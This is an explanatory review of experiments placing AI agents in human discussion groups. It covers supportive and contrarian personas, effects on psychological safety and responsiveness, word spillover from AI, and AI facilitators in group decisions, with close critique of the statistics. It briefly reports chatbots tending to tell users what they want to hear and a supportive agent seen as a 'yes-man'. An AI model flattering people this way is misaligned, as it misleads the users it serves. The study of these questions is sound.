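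Two raters, who did not know which groups contained agents, scored each chat from 1 to 5 on ideas, engagement and progress. Their scores agreed well. Participants rated their psychological safety using seven statements, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team", and rated their satisfaction with the teamwork.

### The effects differ between tasks

The paper's main results compare groups of two people and one agent with all-human groups. A contrarian agent lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations and discussion quality by 0.86. A supportive agent raised discussion quality by 0.59 but did not reliably change psychological safety.

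These effects come from the movie-plot groups alone, although Yan and colleagues present them as effects across all three tasks. Their statistical model allows a persona's effect to differ between tasks and uses the movie-plot task as the baseline, so its figure for "one contrarian agent" is the effect in that task. The effects in the other tasks can be calculated from the averages in the paper's appendix. The table gives the difference from all-human groups in standard deviations.

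| Outcome | AI member | Movie plot | Self-driving car | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | Supportive | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Psychological safety | Contrarian | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Discussion quality | Supportive | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| Discussion quality | Contrarian | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Individual gain | Supportive | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Individual gain | Contrarian | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.85 |

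Supportive agents raised discussion ratings by a similar amount in every task. Contrarian agents lowered them substantially only for the movie plot. In the other two tasks, their estimated effects were close to zero, but each estimate is uncertain by nearly half a standard deviation in either direction, so moderate harm remains possible. The difference in their effect between the movie plot and the survival ranking was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

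A contrarian manner may suit some tasks better than others. A member who doubts that a compass is useful invites the others to explain what they would do with it, but one who writes "not convinced" about a plot idea gives them little to work with. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

People felt noticeably less safe with a contrarian agent, but not unsafe. In movie-plot groups with two people, the median safety score was about 40 out of 49 with a supportive agent and 35 with a contrarian one. These scores correspond to average answers of 5.7 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale, so most people with a contrarian teammate still leaned towards calling the group safe.

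### What did not survive correction

An experiment with this many outcomes and compositions will produce some striking differences by chance. Yan and colleagues therefore used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In the movie-plot task, people with one contrarian agent were 0.41 standard deviations less satisfied with the teamwork (uncorrected p = 0.035). This was the smallest p-value among the satisfaction model's 18 coefficients, so the corrected value is about 18 × 0.035 = 0.63, and no effect on satisfaction was statistically significant after correction.

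Most results for two AI members were also not statistically significant after correction. In the movie-plot task, two supportive agents raised discussion quality by 0.64, slightly more than one did, but the corrected p-value was 0.07. Two contrarian agents lowered it by 0.75, with a corrected p-value of 0.18. These results are inconclusive and are not evidence that a second agent cancels the effect of the first.

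Only one of the results for two agents on safety, satisfaction and discussion quality stayed significant after correction, and only barely. Two contrarian agents lowered psychological safety by 0.88 in the movie-plot task (corrected p = 0.049). The estimates for the other two tasks were also large, at −0.58 and −0.60. Being the only person in a group with two dismissive teammates seems to be unpleasant whatever the task, but each of these estimates is based on only about 30 people.

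Groups with one supportive and one challenging agent mostly fell between the extremes. Their discussion quality differed from that of all-human groups by +0.13, −0.23 and +0.18 in the three tasks, but none of these differences was reliable. These groups were the experiment's closest test of a blend of support and challenge, though two agents with opposite manners are a poor substitute for a single agent that combines them.

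The effects barely changed when Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well participants had detected the AI members. They also report that both good and bad detectors felt safer with supportive agents than with contrarian ones, but the numbers behind this claim cannot be right. The paper gives the same gap of 38.8 points for all three tasks and both levels of detection, on a questionnaire scored from 7 to 49. The average score in the whole sample was about 38, so the paper appears to report an average instead of a difference.

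### Why people improved at the survival ranking

People who had worked with one contrarian agent improved their survival rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people from all-human groups (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.19). The paper's other figure, 0.88, is how much larger the contrarian agent's effect was in this task than in the movie-plot task. Yan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which contrarian agents help people analyse a problem but worsen the social climate.

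The gains and harms in that trade-off came from different groups. The people who gained were doing the survival ranking, where a contrarian agent left discussion quality almost unchanged and lowered safety by 0.31, a drop that could be due to chance. The clear social harms appeared in the movie-plot task, where nobody gained anything. So the experiment does not show that the same people got better rankings and worse discussions.

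It is also doubtful that disagreement caused the gain. In the survival task, people from every kind of mixed group improved more than people from all-human groups.

| Group | Extra gain over all-human groups | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, one contrarian agent | 0.85 | below 0.001 |
| One person, two supportive agents | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| One person, one agent of each kind | 0.46 | 0.21 |
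| One person, two contrarian agents | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Two people, one supportive agent | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The second-largest gain came from working with two agents instructed to agree and encourage. If disagreement were the reason for the gains, two contrarian agents should have helped more than two supportive ones, but the estimated gain was larger with the supportive pair. The difference between one contrarian and one supportive agent was 0.46 standard deviations, which was also not significant after correction. These results fit the simpler explanation that people learned useful facts about survival from the agents. The contrarian agent may have passed on more of these facts because it is difficult to object to a ranking without giving a reason.

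Older research does give some grounds for expecting dissent to help. Yan and colleagues cite Nemeth and Wachtler (1983), who compared majority and minority influence on creative problem solving, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), who studied dissent in hidden-profile tasks. In Yan and colleagues' summary, this work shows that structured dissent can improve problem solving under some conditions, especially when a problem has a demonstrably correct answer. Of the three tasks, only the survival ranking has an answer key.

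The word *structured* matters in that summary. Yan and colleagues also cite Jehn (1995) and De Dreu and Weingart (2003) for the point that unmanaged dissent can make members feel less safe and less included. Researchers distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is friction between the people doing it. An agent that questions the value of a map creates task conflict. If it then adds "whatever", it probably creates relationship conflict too, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

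*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research on the devil's advocate, a member whose job is to challenge the prevailing opinion. The technique can lead to better and more creative decisions, but constantly playing the antagonist is hard for a human member, both practically and socially. An AI agent has no friendships in the group to protect. The review also notes that research on AI devil's advocates has concentrated on decisions with verifiable answers, so those studies give little reason to expect a benefit for something like a movie plot. A devil's advocate is usually assigned the role openly, whereas participants in this experiment had no way of knowing that their teammate had been instructed to disagree.

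In the creative and ethical tasks, no group composition produced a reliable gain. The five estimates for mixed groups ranged from −0.03 to 0.34 for the movie plot and from −0.02 to 0.50 for the self-driving car, where the largest was for people who had worked with two supportive agents. Eight of the ten estimates are positive, so having an agent in the group may have a modest benefit. But ten minutes of discussion is a short time to get better at inventing plots or reasoning about ethics, and there were too few groups to detect a small improvement.

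### How the students' conversations changed

In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) examined the movie-plot conversations message by message. The 224 university students worked in 97 groups: 30 with three students, 33 with two students and a supportive agent, and 34 with two students and a contrarian agent. The task, the agents' instructions and the pilot results match those of Yan and colleagues, so the two papers probably share data.

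Two coders sorted 2,879 messages into seven categories: new ideas, elaborations, challenges, agreements, combinations of several ideas, reflections on how the group was doing, and off-task remarks. Jin and colleagues then calculated how likely each kind of message was to follow another. In groups with a contrarian agent, a challenge was 26 percentage points more likely to follow a new idea, and 33 points more likely to follow an elaboration, than in groups with a supportive agent.

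In all-human groups, people often responded to a challenge with a new idea. In groups with a contrarian agent, a challenge was 17 percentage points less likely to lead straight to a new idea, 18 points more likely to lead to another challenge, and 5 points more likely to lead to a reflection on the group's progress. Groups with a supportive agent returned to new ideas more readily. After a reflection, for example, a new idea was 22 points more likely to come next than in an all-human group.

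Jin and colleagues also looked for longer sequences that are productive according to theories of collaboration. One such sequence starts with an idea, followed by a challenge to it and then a proposal that combines several ideas.

| Sequence | All-human groups | With supportive agent | With contrarian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea, challenge, combination | 13% | 12% | 38% |
| Challenge, elaboration, combination | 0% | 0% | 26% |
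| Idea, agreement, combination | 20% | 45% | 38% |
| Idea, elaboration, agreement | 97% | 97% | 68% |

Jin and colleagues call the first sequence "productive friction" and conclude that contrarian agents encouraged it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method they used normally counts a sequence even if other messages come in between, so a challenge and a later combination of ideas may be unrelated. If an agent keeps issuing challenges, almost any group that combines ideas at some point will show the pattern. Combining ideas after agreement was also at least as common in groups with a supportive agent as combining them after a challenge was in groups with a contrarian agent.

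The p-values for the first sequence, 0.045 and 0.023, are also uncertain. The paper describes them as corrected for multiple tests, but an uncorrected test comparing 13 of 34 groups with 4 of 30 gives 0.045. If 0.023 is also uncorrected, adjusting for just the three comparisons between conditions would raise both values above 0.05. The second sequence is more convincing because it appeared in nine groups with a contrarian agent and in no others.

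All these patterns include the agents' own messages, as in the analysis of the survival-ranking chats. Jin and colleagues report that AI members wrote most of the challenges, so much of the change in the conversation was the agent following its instructions.

Their analysis of individual speakers gives a better idea of what the students themselves did. They grouped all 291 speakers, human and AI, by the mix of messages each one wrote. In one group of seven speakers, all of them agents, 45% of messages were challenges. A milder group of 51 challengers included 42 students. The largest group, with 164 speakers, mostly offered ideas and agreed with others. They say that agents were concentrated in the challenging groups, but by their own counts, 31 of the 67 agents were in the largest group and only 16 were in the two challenging ones.

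Five students used 42% of their messages to reflect on how the group was doing, and no agent did. Jin and colleagues consider this kind of regulation uniquely human. But five of 224 students is about 2%, and at that rate one would expect only one or two such speakers among 67 agents, so finding none is not surprising. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the groups of speakers overlapped heavily.

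The students' own reports were clearer. Those with a contrarian agent felt less safe and less satisfied than students in all-human groups, while those with a supportive agent did not differ from students in all-human groups. A randomly chosen student from an all-human group would report feeling safer than one from a group with a contrarian agent about 70% of the time. The drop in satisfaction was statistically significant in this paper but not in the larger one, although both may draw on largely the same students. The larger paper corrected for 18 tests and this one for only a few, which probably explains the difference.

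Students' later individual plots did not become more creative with either persona. Jin and colleagues found no gain using a program that estimates how widely the ideas in a text range in meaning, and Yan and colleagues found none using human raters. Students with a contrarian agent had a more argumentative conversation and enjoyed it less.

### How much the wording explains

Yan and colleagues also counted types of words in the agents' messages, which confirmed that the agents had stuck to their personas. Compared with people, supportive agents used more positive and helpful language, by 0.61 to 0.85 standard deviations. Contrarian agents wrote less positively, used fewer words expressing status and confidence, and used more negative-emotion and moralising words. Message length did not differ reliably between the two kinds of agent, so it cannot explain differences between the personas.

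The researchers then estimated how much of a persona's effect ran through nine such features of wording. The method, called mediation analysis, multiplies two numbers for each feature: how much the persona changes the feature, and how strongly the feature predicts the outcome among groups with the same mix of personas. A change from only supportive to only contrarian agents lowered positive-emotion language by 1.607 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of such language went with discussions rated 0.258 standard deviations better. The part of the effect that ran through positive emotion is therefore

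−1.607 × 0.258 = −0.415

Words about communicating had the opposite effect. Contrarian agents used fewer of them, and groups whose agents used fewer had better-rated discussions. Together, these two differences contributed +0.126. The table shows the totals for the change from supportive to contrarian agents.

| Outcome | Through all nine features | Not through these features |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality | −0.25 (−0.51 to 0.02) | −0.89 (−1.20 to −0.61) |
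| Psychological safety | −0.09 (−0.34 to 0.16) | −0.56 (−0.86 to −0.25) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. For safety, only conflict language made a detectable difference, and it accounted for just −0.06. Yan and colleagues conclude that the effect on safety was largely "non-linguistic" and suggest that turn-taking or reply timing may have caused it.

That is unlikely, because the agents could influence people only by posting text, and both personas posted on the same schedule. More likely, counting words misses most of what makes a message unpleasant. "Really?" is a neutral word, but it can feel dismissive when it is the only response to somebody's suggestion. A program that looks at each message without the one before it cannot detect this. The remaining effect probably came from what the agents said and how people reacted to it, neither of which the nine measures capture well.

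The analysis also does not establish that cheerful words improve discussions, because Yan and colleagues randomised the persona as a whole. An agent that writes "good idea" more often may also ask more questions or build on more suggestions. To find out whether the words matter, they would need to compare agents that differ only in positive language.

### Whose discussion did the raters score?

The raters scored whole transcripts, including everything the agents wrote. In a group of two people and one agent, the agent writes a good part of the conversation, and in a group with two agents, the agents may write most of it. A supportive agent that offers well-explained ideas and asks for opinions can raise the score even if the two people write exactly what they would have written without it. A higher score therefore means that the whole conversation was better by the raters' standards, but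 the people may not have discussed the problem any better.

The scoring guide makes this problem worse because it overlaps with the agents' instructions. The lowest engagement score is for groups whose members ignore or dismiss ideas, and the contrarian agent was told to dismiss suggestions. The highest progress score is for groups that reach a clear, well-reasoned consensus, which the contrarian agent was told to interrupt and the supportive agent was told to build. Keeping the raters unaware of who was an agent does not remove this overlap, because they still had to apply the guide to the agents' messages. But the guide also gives credit when members challenge and refine one another's ideas, which may partly explain why contrarian agents did not lower the scores in every task.

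The psychological safety scores avoid part of the problem because they are self-reported. But the questionnaire items refer to "members of this team", and the agent was one of them. Someone who reports that a teammate might deliberately undermine their work may be thinking only of the agent and feel comfortable with the other person.

The researchers could address the first problem without a new experiment. They could remove the agents' messages from the transcripts and have new raters score what the people wrote, although some replies would be hard to understand on their own. They could also count how often people explained their ideas or answered each other. Supportive agents raised discussion scores in all three tasks without producing a reliable individual gain, which gives reason to suspect that much of the improvement was in the agents' own contributions.

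### Personas and default behaviour

The experiment tested agents instructed to be supportive or contrarian, but none with a neutral persona. We therefore can't tell from it how much of the benefit of a supportive agent comes from its supportiveness and how much from having any fluent and knowledgeable member in the group. But comparing the two kinds of agent with each other clearly shows that manner affects discussion ratings. In groups with two people, supportive agents led to better-rated discussions than contrarian ones in all three tasks, by 1.45 standard deviations for the movie plot and by nearly 0.8 for each of the other two.

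An agent without instructions about its manner would probably be closer to the supportive persona. Jennifer Watters, a primary-school teacher in New York quoted by Education Week (2026), finds that chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, though this is one teacher's impression of one-to-one chats. The supportive persona also invited quieter views and voiced gentle disagreement. An agent that only agreed with everyone might make a group feel comfortable without improving the discussion.

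The contrarian persona, however, is one that someone has to request. Few people would deploy an agent that writes "idc" to colleagues, so the largest harms in the experiment are weak evidence about ordinary AI members. They are more relevant to deliberate disruption and to well-meant attempts to add a critical voice to a group. Yan and colleagues suggest that a critical agent should soften its challenges and acknowledge other people's contributions. They did not test such an agent, so it is unclear whether it would keep the advantage seen in the survival ranking.

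## How does an AI member change the way the humans treat one another?

When an AI member does much of the talking, the human members may respond less to each other and feel less part of the group. The main evidence for this comes from 33 small student teams, but a larger study from the same laboratory found no drop in responsiveness. An AI member can also make a discussion less stressful, because people can ask it awkward questions without worrying about its feelings.

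### Measuring the talk between people

To find out how people treat one another, researchers need to score each speaker separately instead of rating the whole transcript. They can count each person's messages and words, measure how closely a message relates to what others have written and how much new information it adds, or check whether people start using the AI's words.

Group Communication Analysis does much of this automatically. It gives each speaker six scores, most of which depend on how similar in meaning each message is to earlier ones (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025, *Read the Room or Lead the Room*).

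Suppose a team is planning a mountain rescue. Ana writes that a storm will reach the summit at four. Ben replies that rescuers on foot would have to leave by noon. The AI member adds that the storm is a very important factor. Ana then tells Ben that it is already eleven. The table gives invented similarities between the messages.

| | Ana's first message | Ben's message | The AI's message |
|---|---|---|---|
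| Ben's message | 0.5 | | |
| The AI's message | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Ana's second message | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

*Responsivity* is how closely a speaker's messages relate to other members' earlier ones. Ana's is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35. *Social impact* is how closely other members' later messages relate to the speaker's. Ben's is (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45. *Internal cohesion* is how similar a speaker's own messages are to each other, which is 0.2 for Ana. *Newness* is how much of a message nobody has mentioned before. It is low for the AI's message because Ana had already brought up the storm. *Participation* compares how much a speaker contributes with an equal share, and *communication density* is roughly the amount of meaning per word.

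Ana's responsivity of 0.35 combines a close response to Ben with almost none to the AI. Someone who listens to the other person and ignores the AI can therefore get a low score. To measure how people respond to one another, researchers would have to leave the AI's messages out of the calculation. Similarity is also an imperfect sign of listening. "No, that's too late" would be a direct reply to Ben, but a computer may find little similarity between the two messages.

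### The mountain-rescue teams

Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, used this method in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026). Students had about 18 minutes to decide in a text chat whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded near a summit. Partway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen teams had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI. The AI ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had the persona of a peer called Clever Lamarr.

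SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports that the AI talked the most in all 16 teams that included it, but its messages contained significantly less new information than the students' did. The students in those teams also scored lower than students in all-human teams on several measures.

| Average per student | With an AI member | All-human team |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
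| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging (questionnaire) | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Students with an AI member on their team scored about a third lower on both responsivity and social impact. The difference in belonging, which covered feeling valued, accepted and connected, was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. Students with an AI member also had a significantly weaker sense that everyone had an equal voice and influence. The newness and density of the students' own messages did not differ significantly, so they seem to have had as much to say but responded less to what others said.

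It is less clear that the students responded less to each other. In its standard form, the method averages over all teammates, including the AI, so lower scores could mean that students ignored the AI. There is some reason to doubt this, because the AI's social impact did not differ significantly from the students', which suggests that students took up its messages about as much as anyone's. The method also covers only a set number of previous turns, so an AI that posts often can push one student's message out of range before another student answers it.

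Students in the mixed teams also had lower participation scores, and SmarterArticles suggests that the AI crowded them out. But the way the scores are calculated may explain the difference. The standard score measures participation relative to an equal share, so the scores in a team average zero. If the AI writes more than its share, the students' average must be below zero, even if they write as much as they would have without it.

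Another problem, which Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, is that the AI took the place of a third student. Someone with only one human teammate has fewer people to feel connected to, whatever the AI does. Comparing the mixed teams with pairs of students without an AI would show how much of the difference comes from the AI itself.

In the mixed teams, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −0.52). This correlation comes from only 16 teams, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03. The causation could also run the other way, since the AI's share rises when students who feel unwelcome stop writing.

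### A larger study with a different result

Choi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had earlier compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent. The teams had 20 minutes to rank items for survival on the Moon or in a cold wilderness. Students with an AI teammate averaged 0.092 for responsivity, compared with 0.080 in all-human teams, and their social impact was also slightly higher. Neither difference was significant, but both were in the opposite direction from those in the rescue study.

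The AI member was no more restrained in this study. It sent an average of 23 messages of about 31 words each, while each human teammate sent 17 messages of about eight words. It therefore wrote roughly 70% of its team's words, although it was told to keep its replies short. It also repeated itself more and added less new information than the students did. If a talkative, repetitive AI were enough to make people less responsive, the students in these teams should have been less responsive.

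The task may explain the difference. People ranking the same 15 items have to keep mentioning them, which makes their messages similar, whereas people discussing a moral dilemma can more easily fail to address one another's points. The rescue result may also be partly due to chance or to the particular agent, a small model that Graffius considers unrepresentative of AI members in general.

The students in the ranking study did change what they said. Once they had recognised the AI by its flat tone and long messages, they began to treat it as a secretary, asking it to go over the list again or say what was left. Choi and colleagues conclude that students left more of the reasoning to the AI and took on more of the social side of the conversation. In teams with an AI, about 12.6% of the students' words were social, compared with 9.6% in all-human teams. The evidence for this difference is weaker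 than the reported p-value suggests, because the test treated messages from the same person as independent.

The AI's mistakes could also bring people together. When one student praised the team's work with the slang word "fire", the AI replied that fire cannot burn on the Moon. The student explained that it was an expression, and the other student wrote "LOLOLOL".

Results on how much people say and how included they feel also differ between studies. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, human-only teams said they learned more from one another and considered ideas more inclusively. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that teams with an AI communicated less often and more briefly than human teams, even though the AI communicated more than its human teammates. But in Yan and colleagues' survival-ranking groups, people wrote about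 as many messages with an AI member as without one. Those agents wrote short messages on a limited schedule, which probably left people more room to talk.

### How an AI's words enter human conversation

An AI can influence how people talk to each other even when it is silent or gone. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested this in two experiments.

In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. ChatGPT suggested warm, empathetic replies to some participants and formal replies to others. Each participant then talked for about five minutes with an experimenter who did not know which version they had used.

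People who have just dealt with the same complaints will use many of the same words anyway. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared what each participant said with the words in that participant's own conversation with the assistant, and with the words in the conversation of a randomly chosen participant who had used the other version. The words differed between versions. "Sorry", for example, appeared in 35 conversations with the empathetic assistant but only three with the formal one.

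On average, each utterance contained 3.00 words from the participant's own conversation and 2.79 from the other person's (p = 0.0185). The difference of 0.21 is one extra word in about five utterances. Riedl and colleagues report about one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but this does not fit their figures. Even their larger estimate, an increase of 16%, would add less than half a word per utterance.

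The effect remained when Riedl and colleagues left out utterances that mentioned the AI, and they interpret it as largely unconscious. But some of it may have been deliberate, because the experimenter asked what approach a customer service team should take, and someone whose assistant kept apologising may have concluded that apologising works. The researchers acknowledge that written instructions would probably have a similar effect.

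The second experiment comes closer to a group discussion. Twenty teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call solving a puzzle. A voice introduced as an AI "Puzzle Master" gave hints at fixed times. The voice was prerecorded and could not respond to anyone, so it was hardly a member of the team. The researchers varied whether it sounded human or robotic and whether its hints were helpful.

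They then measured how often teams switched to the voice's words, for instance from "diamonds" to "gems". Their estimates for the main terms in the puzzle imply the following changes after the voice had spoken:

| Voice | Helpful hints | Unhelpful hints |
|---|---|---|
| Human-sounding | +15 percentage points | +11 percentage points |
| Robotic | +6 percentage points | −1 percentage point |

Riedl and colleagues write that teams resisted the main terms when the hints were unhelpful, but these estimates support this only for the robotic voice. Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned, as one would expect after a hint.

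The evidence on relations between people is more tentative. Riedl and colleagues used pronouns as a sign of cohesion. Teams that heard unhelpful hints in a human-sounding voice rarely said "we", while teams that heard them in a robotic voice showed the strongest cohesion by this measure. The researchers suggest that people united against an obvious outsider, and 77% of all participants did not consider the AI part of their team. But each condition had only five teams, there was no comparison group without a voice, and the researchers compared total pronoun counts, which also depend on how much each team talked.

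### Five weeks with the same AI member

A negative effect that appears in one short session might fade as people get used to the AI. The rescue study found no sign that the gap between mixed and all-human teams changed during the chat, and it describes the effect as immediate. But with 33 teams, the study could easily have missed a gradual change, and 18 minutes gave people very little time to get used to the AI.

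*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams over five weekly sessions, with about ten minutes of chat in each. Every team had an AI member called Alex Ivy. In nine teams it questioned quick agreement, and in the other eight it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions others had overlooked. The software limited it to about 30% of the turns so it would not crowd out the students.

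Students used fewer expressions of agreement, less social language and fewer exclamation marks when replying to Alex Ivy, an AI, than when replying to each other. Most of the friendly exchanges were apparently between students.

After each session, students rated whether team members combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Ratings from teams with the supportive agent started lower than those from teams with the challenging agent but ended higher (p = 0.015). The students' spoken reflections showed a similar reversal in positive language. Yet students rated the supportive agent less helpful in every session, and their descriptions of it included "annoying cheerleader" and "yes-man".

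Nixon and colleagues offer two explanations. Encouraging quiet members may have taken time to have an effect, or students may have bonded over an unhelpful teammate. The evidence for bonding is that the less helpful a team found its agent, the more it improved (r = 0.64). But teams with the supportive agent rated their agent lower than the other teams did and also improved more, so with 17 teams this correlation may simply reflect the difference between the two agents.

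The study cannot show whether the social drawback fades, because every team had an AI member and students may get better at working together over five weeks with or without one. The comparison between the two agents is also uncertain. The researchers tested the reversal on the same data in which they had noticed it, changed both agents after the first session, and excluded the third session because of a technical fault. Still, the comparison suggests that the agent that looks better for a team in the first week may not look better in the fifth.

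### Asking the machine instead

People sometimes turn to an AI to avoid putting a colleague on the spot. In *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), 45 science and engineering students discussed the ethics of new technology in 15 groups, each with three students, three AI members with different ethical outlooks and an AI facilitator.

Students addressed 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to the AI members. Each student could question three AI members and two other students, so choosing at random would have sent about 60% of the questions to the AI. Students asked one another the other 15 questions, an average of one per group in a session of about 75 minutes. They explained that a follow-up question might seem confrontational and affect their relationship with the other person, but they did not think they could hurt an AI.

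The students rated one another higher than the AI for contributions, diversity of perspectives and influence, so the amount the AI contributed does not explain why they preferred it. One student described asking an AI about an opinion it shared with a person and getting only about 80% of the desired answer.

The need to avoid confrontation may not explain the whole gap. The 60% figure is based on the assumption that each member gave the others the same amount to ask about. Students complained that the AI members stated opinions without giving reasons, which is a good reason to ask them more questions.

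The students also described benefits. They felt able to speak more frankly to the AI members. Because the discussion continued even when the students were silent, they did not have to fill pauses and could think before they wrote. One student pointed out that social welfare students might feel discouraged in a room full of engineers, whereas an AI member could keep raising welfare concerns.

If students would otherwise have kept their questions to themselves, the AI members helped them take part, but if they would have asked each other, the AI members replaced some of the group's human conversation. The student who settled for 80% of an answer seems to have passed up a useful question to a person, but Seo and colleagues had no all-human groups for comparison, so the net effect is unknown. The relief is probably more useful to strangers who meet once than to colleagues who will have to disagree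 again next week.

Most people in these studies knew or soon worked out that they were dealing with an AI. Riedl and colleagues introduced it openly, as did Seo and colleagues. The students in the five-week study rated the AI's helpfulness after each session, and those in the ranking study recognised it by its style. It is less clear whether the students in the rescue study knew that Clever Lamarr was an AI.

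People are frank with an AI partly because they believe it has no feelings to hurt, so an undisclosed AI member would probably relieve less of the pressure. This fits the earlier finding that people offered a chatbot about half as many ideas when they thought it was human. Yan and colleagues tested undisclosed agents and found that even supportive ones did not reliably make people feel safer, and that contrarian ones could make them feel less safe.

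## Do groups decide better with an openly identified AI facilitator?

The evidence is mixed. In one large experiment, groups with an AI facilitator agreed on the right answer much more often. In another, the facilitator got people to share more facts but did not improve their choice. When groups divided money among charities, a task with no right answer, people liked having an AI facilitator, but it did not significantly increase their agreement. It may have changed which charities got the money.

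People who talk with an AI member may do better simply because it gives them useful facts, as probably happened in the survival ranking. A facilitator that has no information about the options can only draw out quiet members, keep track of what people say and question hasty agreement, so any improvement has to come from people making better use of what they already know. It can also do its job without anyone mistaking it for a person.

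### Why groups miss the best option

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to book a hall for a conference. All three know that North Hall is cheap and close to the station. Only Ana knows that South Hall has step-free access, only Ben knows that it has a kitchen, and only Carla knows that it has more seats. Each knows two advantages of North Hall and one of South Hall, so all three come to the meeting preferring North Hall. Together, however, they know three advantages of South Hall and only two of North Hall.

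South Hall looks better than North Hall only if all three private facts come up in the discussion. If each person has a 50% chance of mentioning theirs, this happens in 0.5³, or 12.5%, of groups. If a facilitator raises each person's chance to 70%, it happens in 34% of groups, so about two thirds still miss at least one fact. Even a group that hears every fact may choose North Hall if its members have already spoken up for it and decide that the station matters most.

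### Three experiments

Alsobay and colleagues gave groups the city task, in which all five members start out preferring Myloria although Eldoron is better. Córdova and colleagues, in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had groups choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups divide real money among charities.

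| | City | Professor | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,475 | 414 | 879, in two studies |
| Groups | 281, with five deciding members | 138 groups of three | 293 groups of three |
| AI facilitator | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Is there a right answer? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result without facilitator | 31% chose the best city | 32.6% agreed on the best candidate | High agreement |
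| Result with AI facilitator | 23% | 56.5% | No significant change |

### More facts, but no better choice

Alsobay and colleagues compared groups facilitated by GPT-4o with groups that had a human facilitator, groups that received a one-time message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, and groups with no facilitation. The human facilitator was another person recruited online, not a professional. Both facilitators were told to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons, but neither saw any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted about every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

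| Condition | Extra facts shared | Every member added a fact | Shared facts favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | – | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One-time message | +1.3 | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | +0.4 | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | +2.9 | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o shared 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. This was probably because GPT-4o called on people by name. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators.

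The decisions did not improve. The differences in the last column could all be due to chance. The reported percentages give a 95% confidence interval of about −23 to +6 percentage points for the effect of GPT-4o on choosing Eldoron, so a large benefit is unlikely.

A lack of facts does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Among groups without a facilitator, 60% had shared facts that favoured Eldoron under the task's scoring rule, but only 31% chose it. Groups seem to have given more weight to facts about Myloria. Each extra point for Eldoron was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of choosing it over Myloria, while each extra point for Myloria was associated with about half the odds.

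This could be bias towards the city that everyone preferred at the start, but a group may also have had reasons to weigh the facts differently. The scoring rule gives friendly residents as much weight as good transport, and people planning a large sporting event might reasonably disagree.

### Agreeing more often on a candidate

In the hiring task, each candidate had ten ratings, such as "exceptional" for teaching. Everyone saw four of them, and each member privately saw two more. Participants knew the best candidate had the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each.

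Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored how helpful three interventions would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and an argument for a different candidate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the facilitator prepared that intervention, but cancelled it if somebody posted in the meantime. In one condition, the whole group saw the facilitator's messages, and in another, each member had a private facilitator. With either version, 26 of 46 groups voted unanimously for candidate A, compared with 15 of 46 without a facilitator.

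Córdova and colleagues also report how much facilitation raised the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate. Together with the numbers of correct groups, these odds ratios imply the following counts:

| Condition | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private facilitators | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

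Among the groups that agreed, 65% were right without a facilitator and 69% with one. The facilitator made agreement much more common but hardly more accurate. Groups also agreed on a wrong candidate somewhat more often with a facilitator (25% of cases) than without one (17%).

Counting a split vote as a failure makes sense here, because participants earned a bonus only if they all voted for the best candidate. The facilitator's benefit could be much smaller for a committee that decides by majority. If two thirds of the split groups in every condition had a majority for A, the success rates would be about 66% without a facilitator and 69% with one. The researchers have the individual votes, so they could check this.

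### Why the two results differ

The difference between the city and hiring results is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the gain in the hiring task runs from about 7 to 41 percentage points and does not overlap with the interval for the city task.

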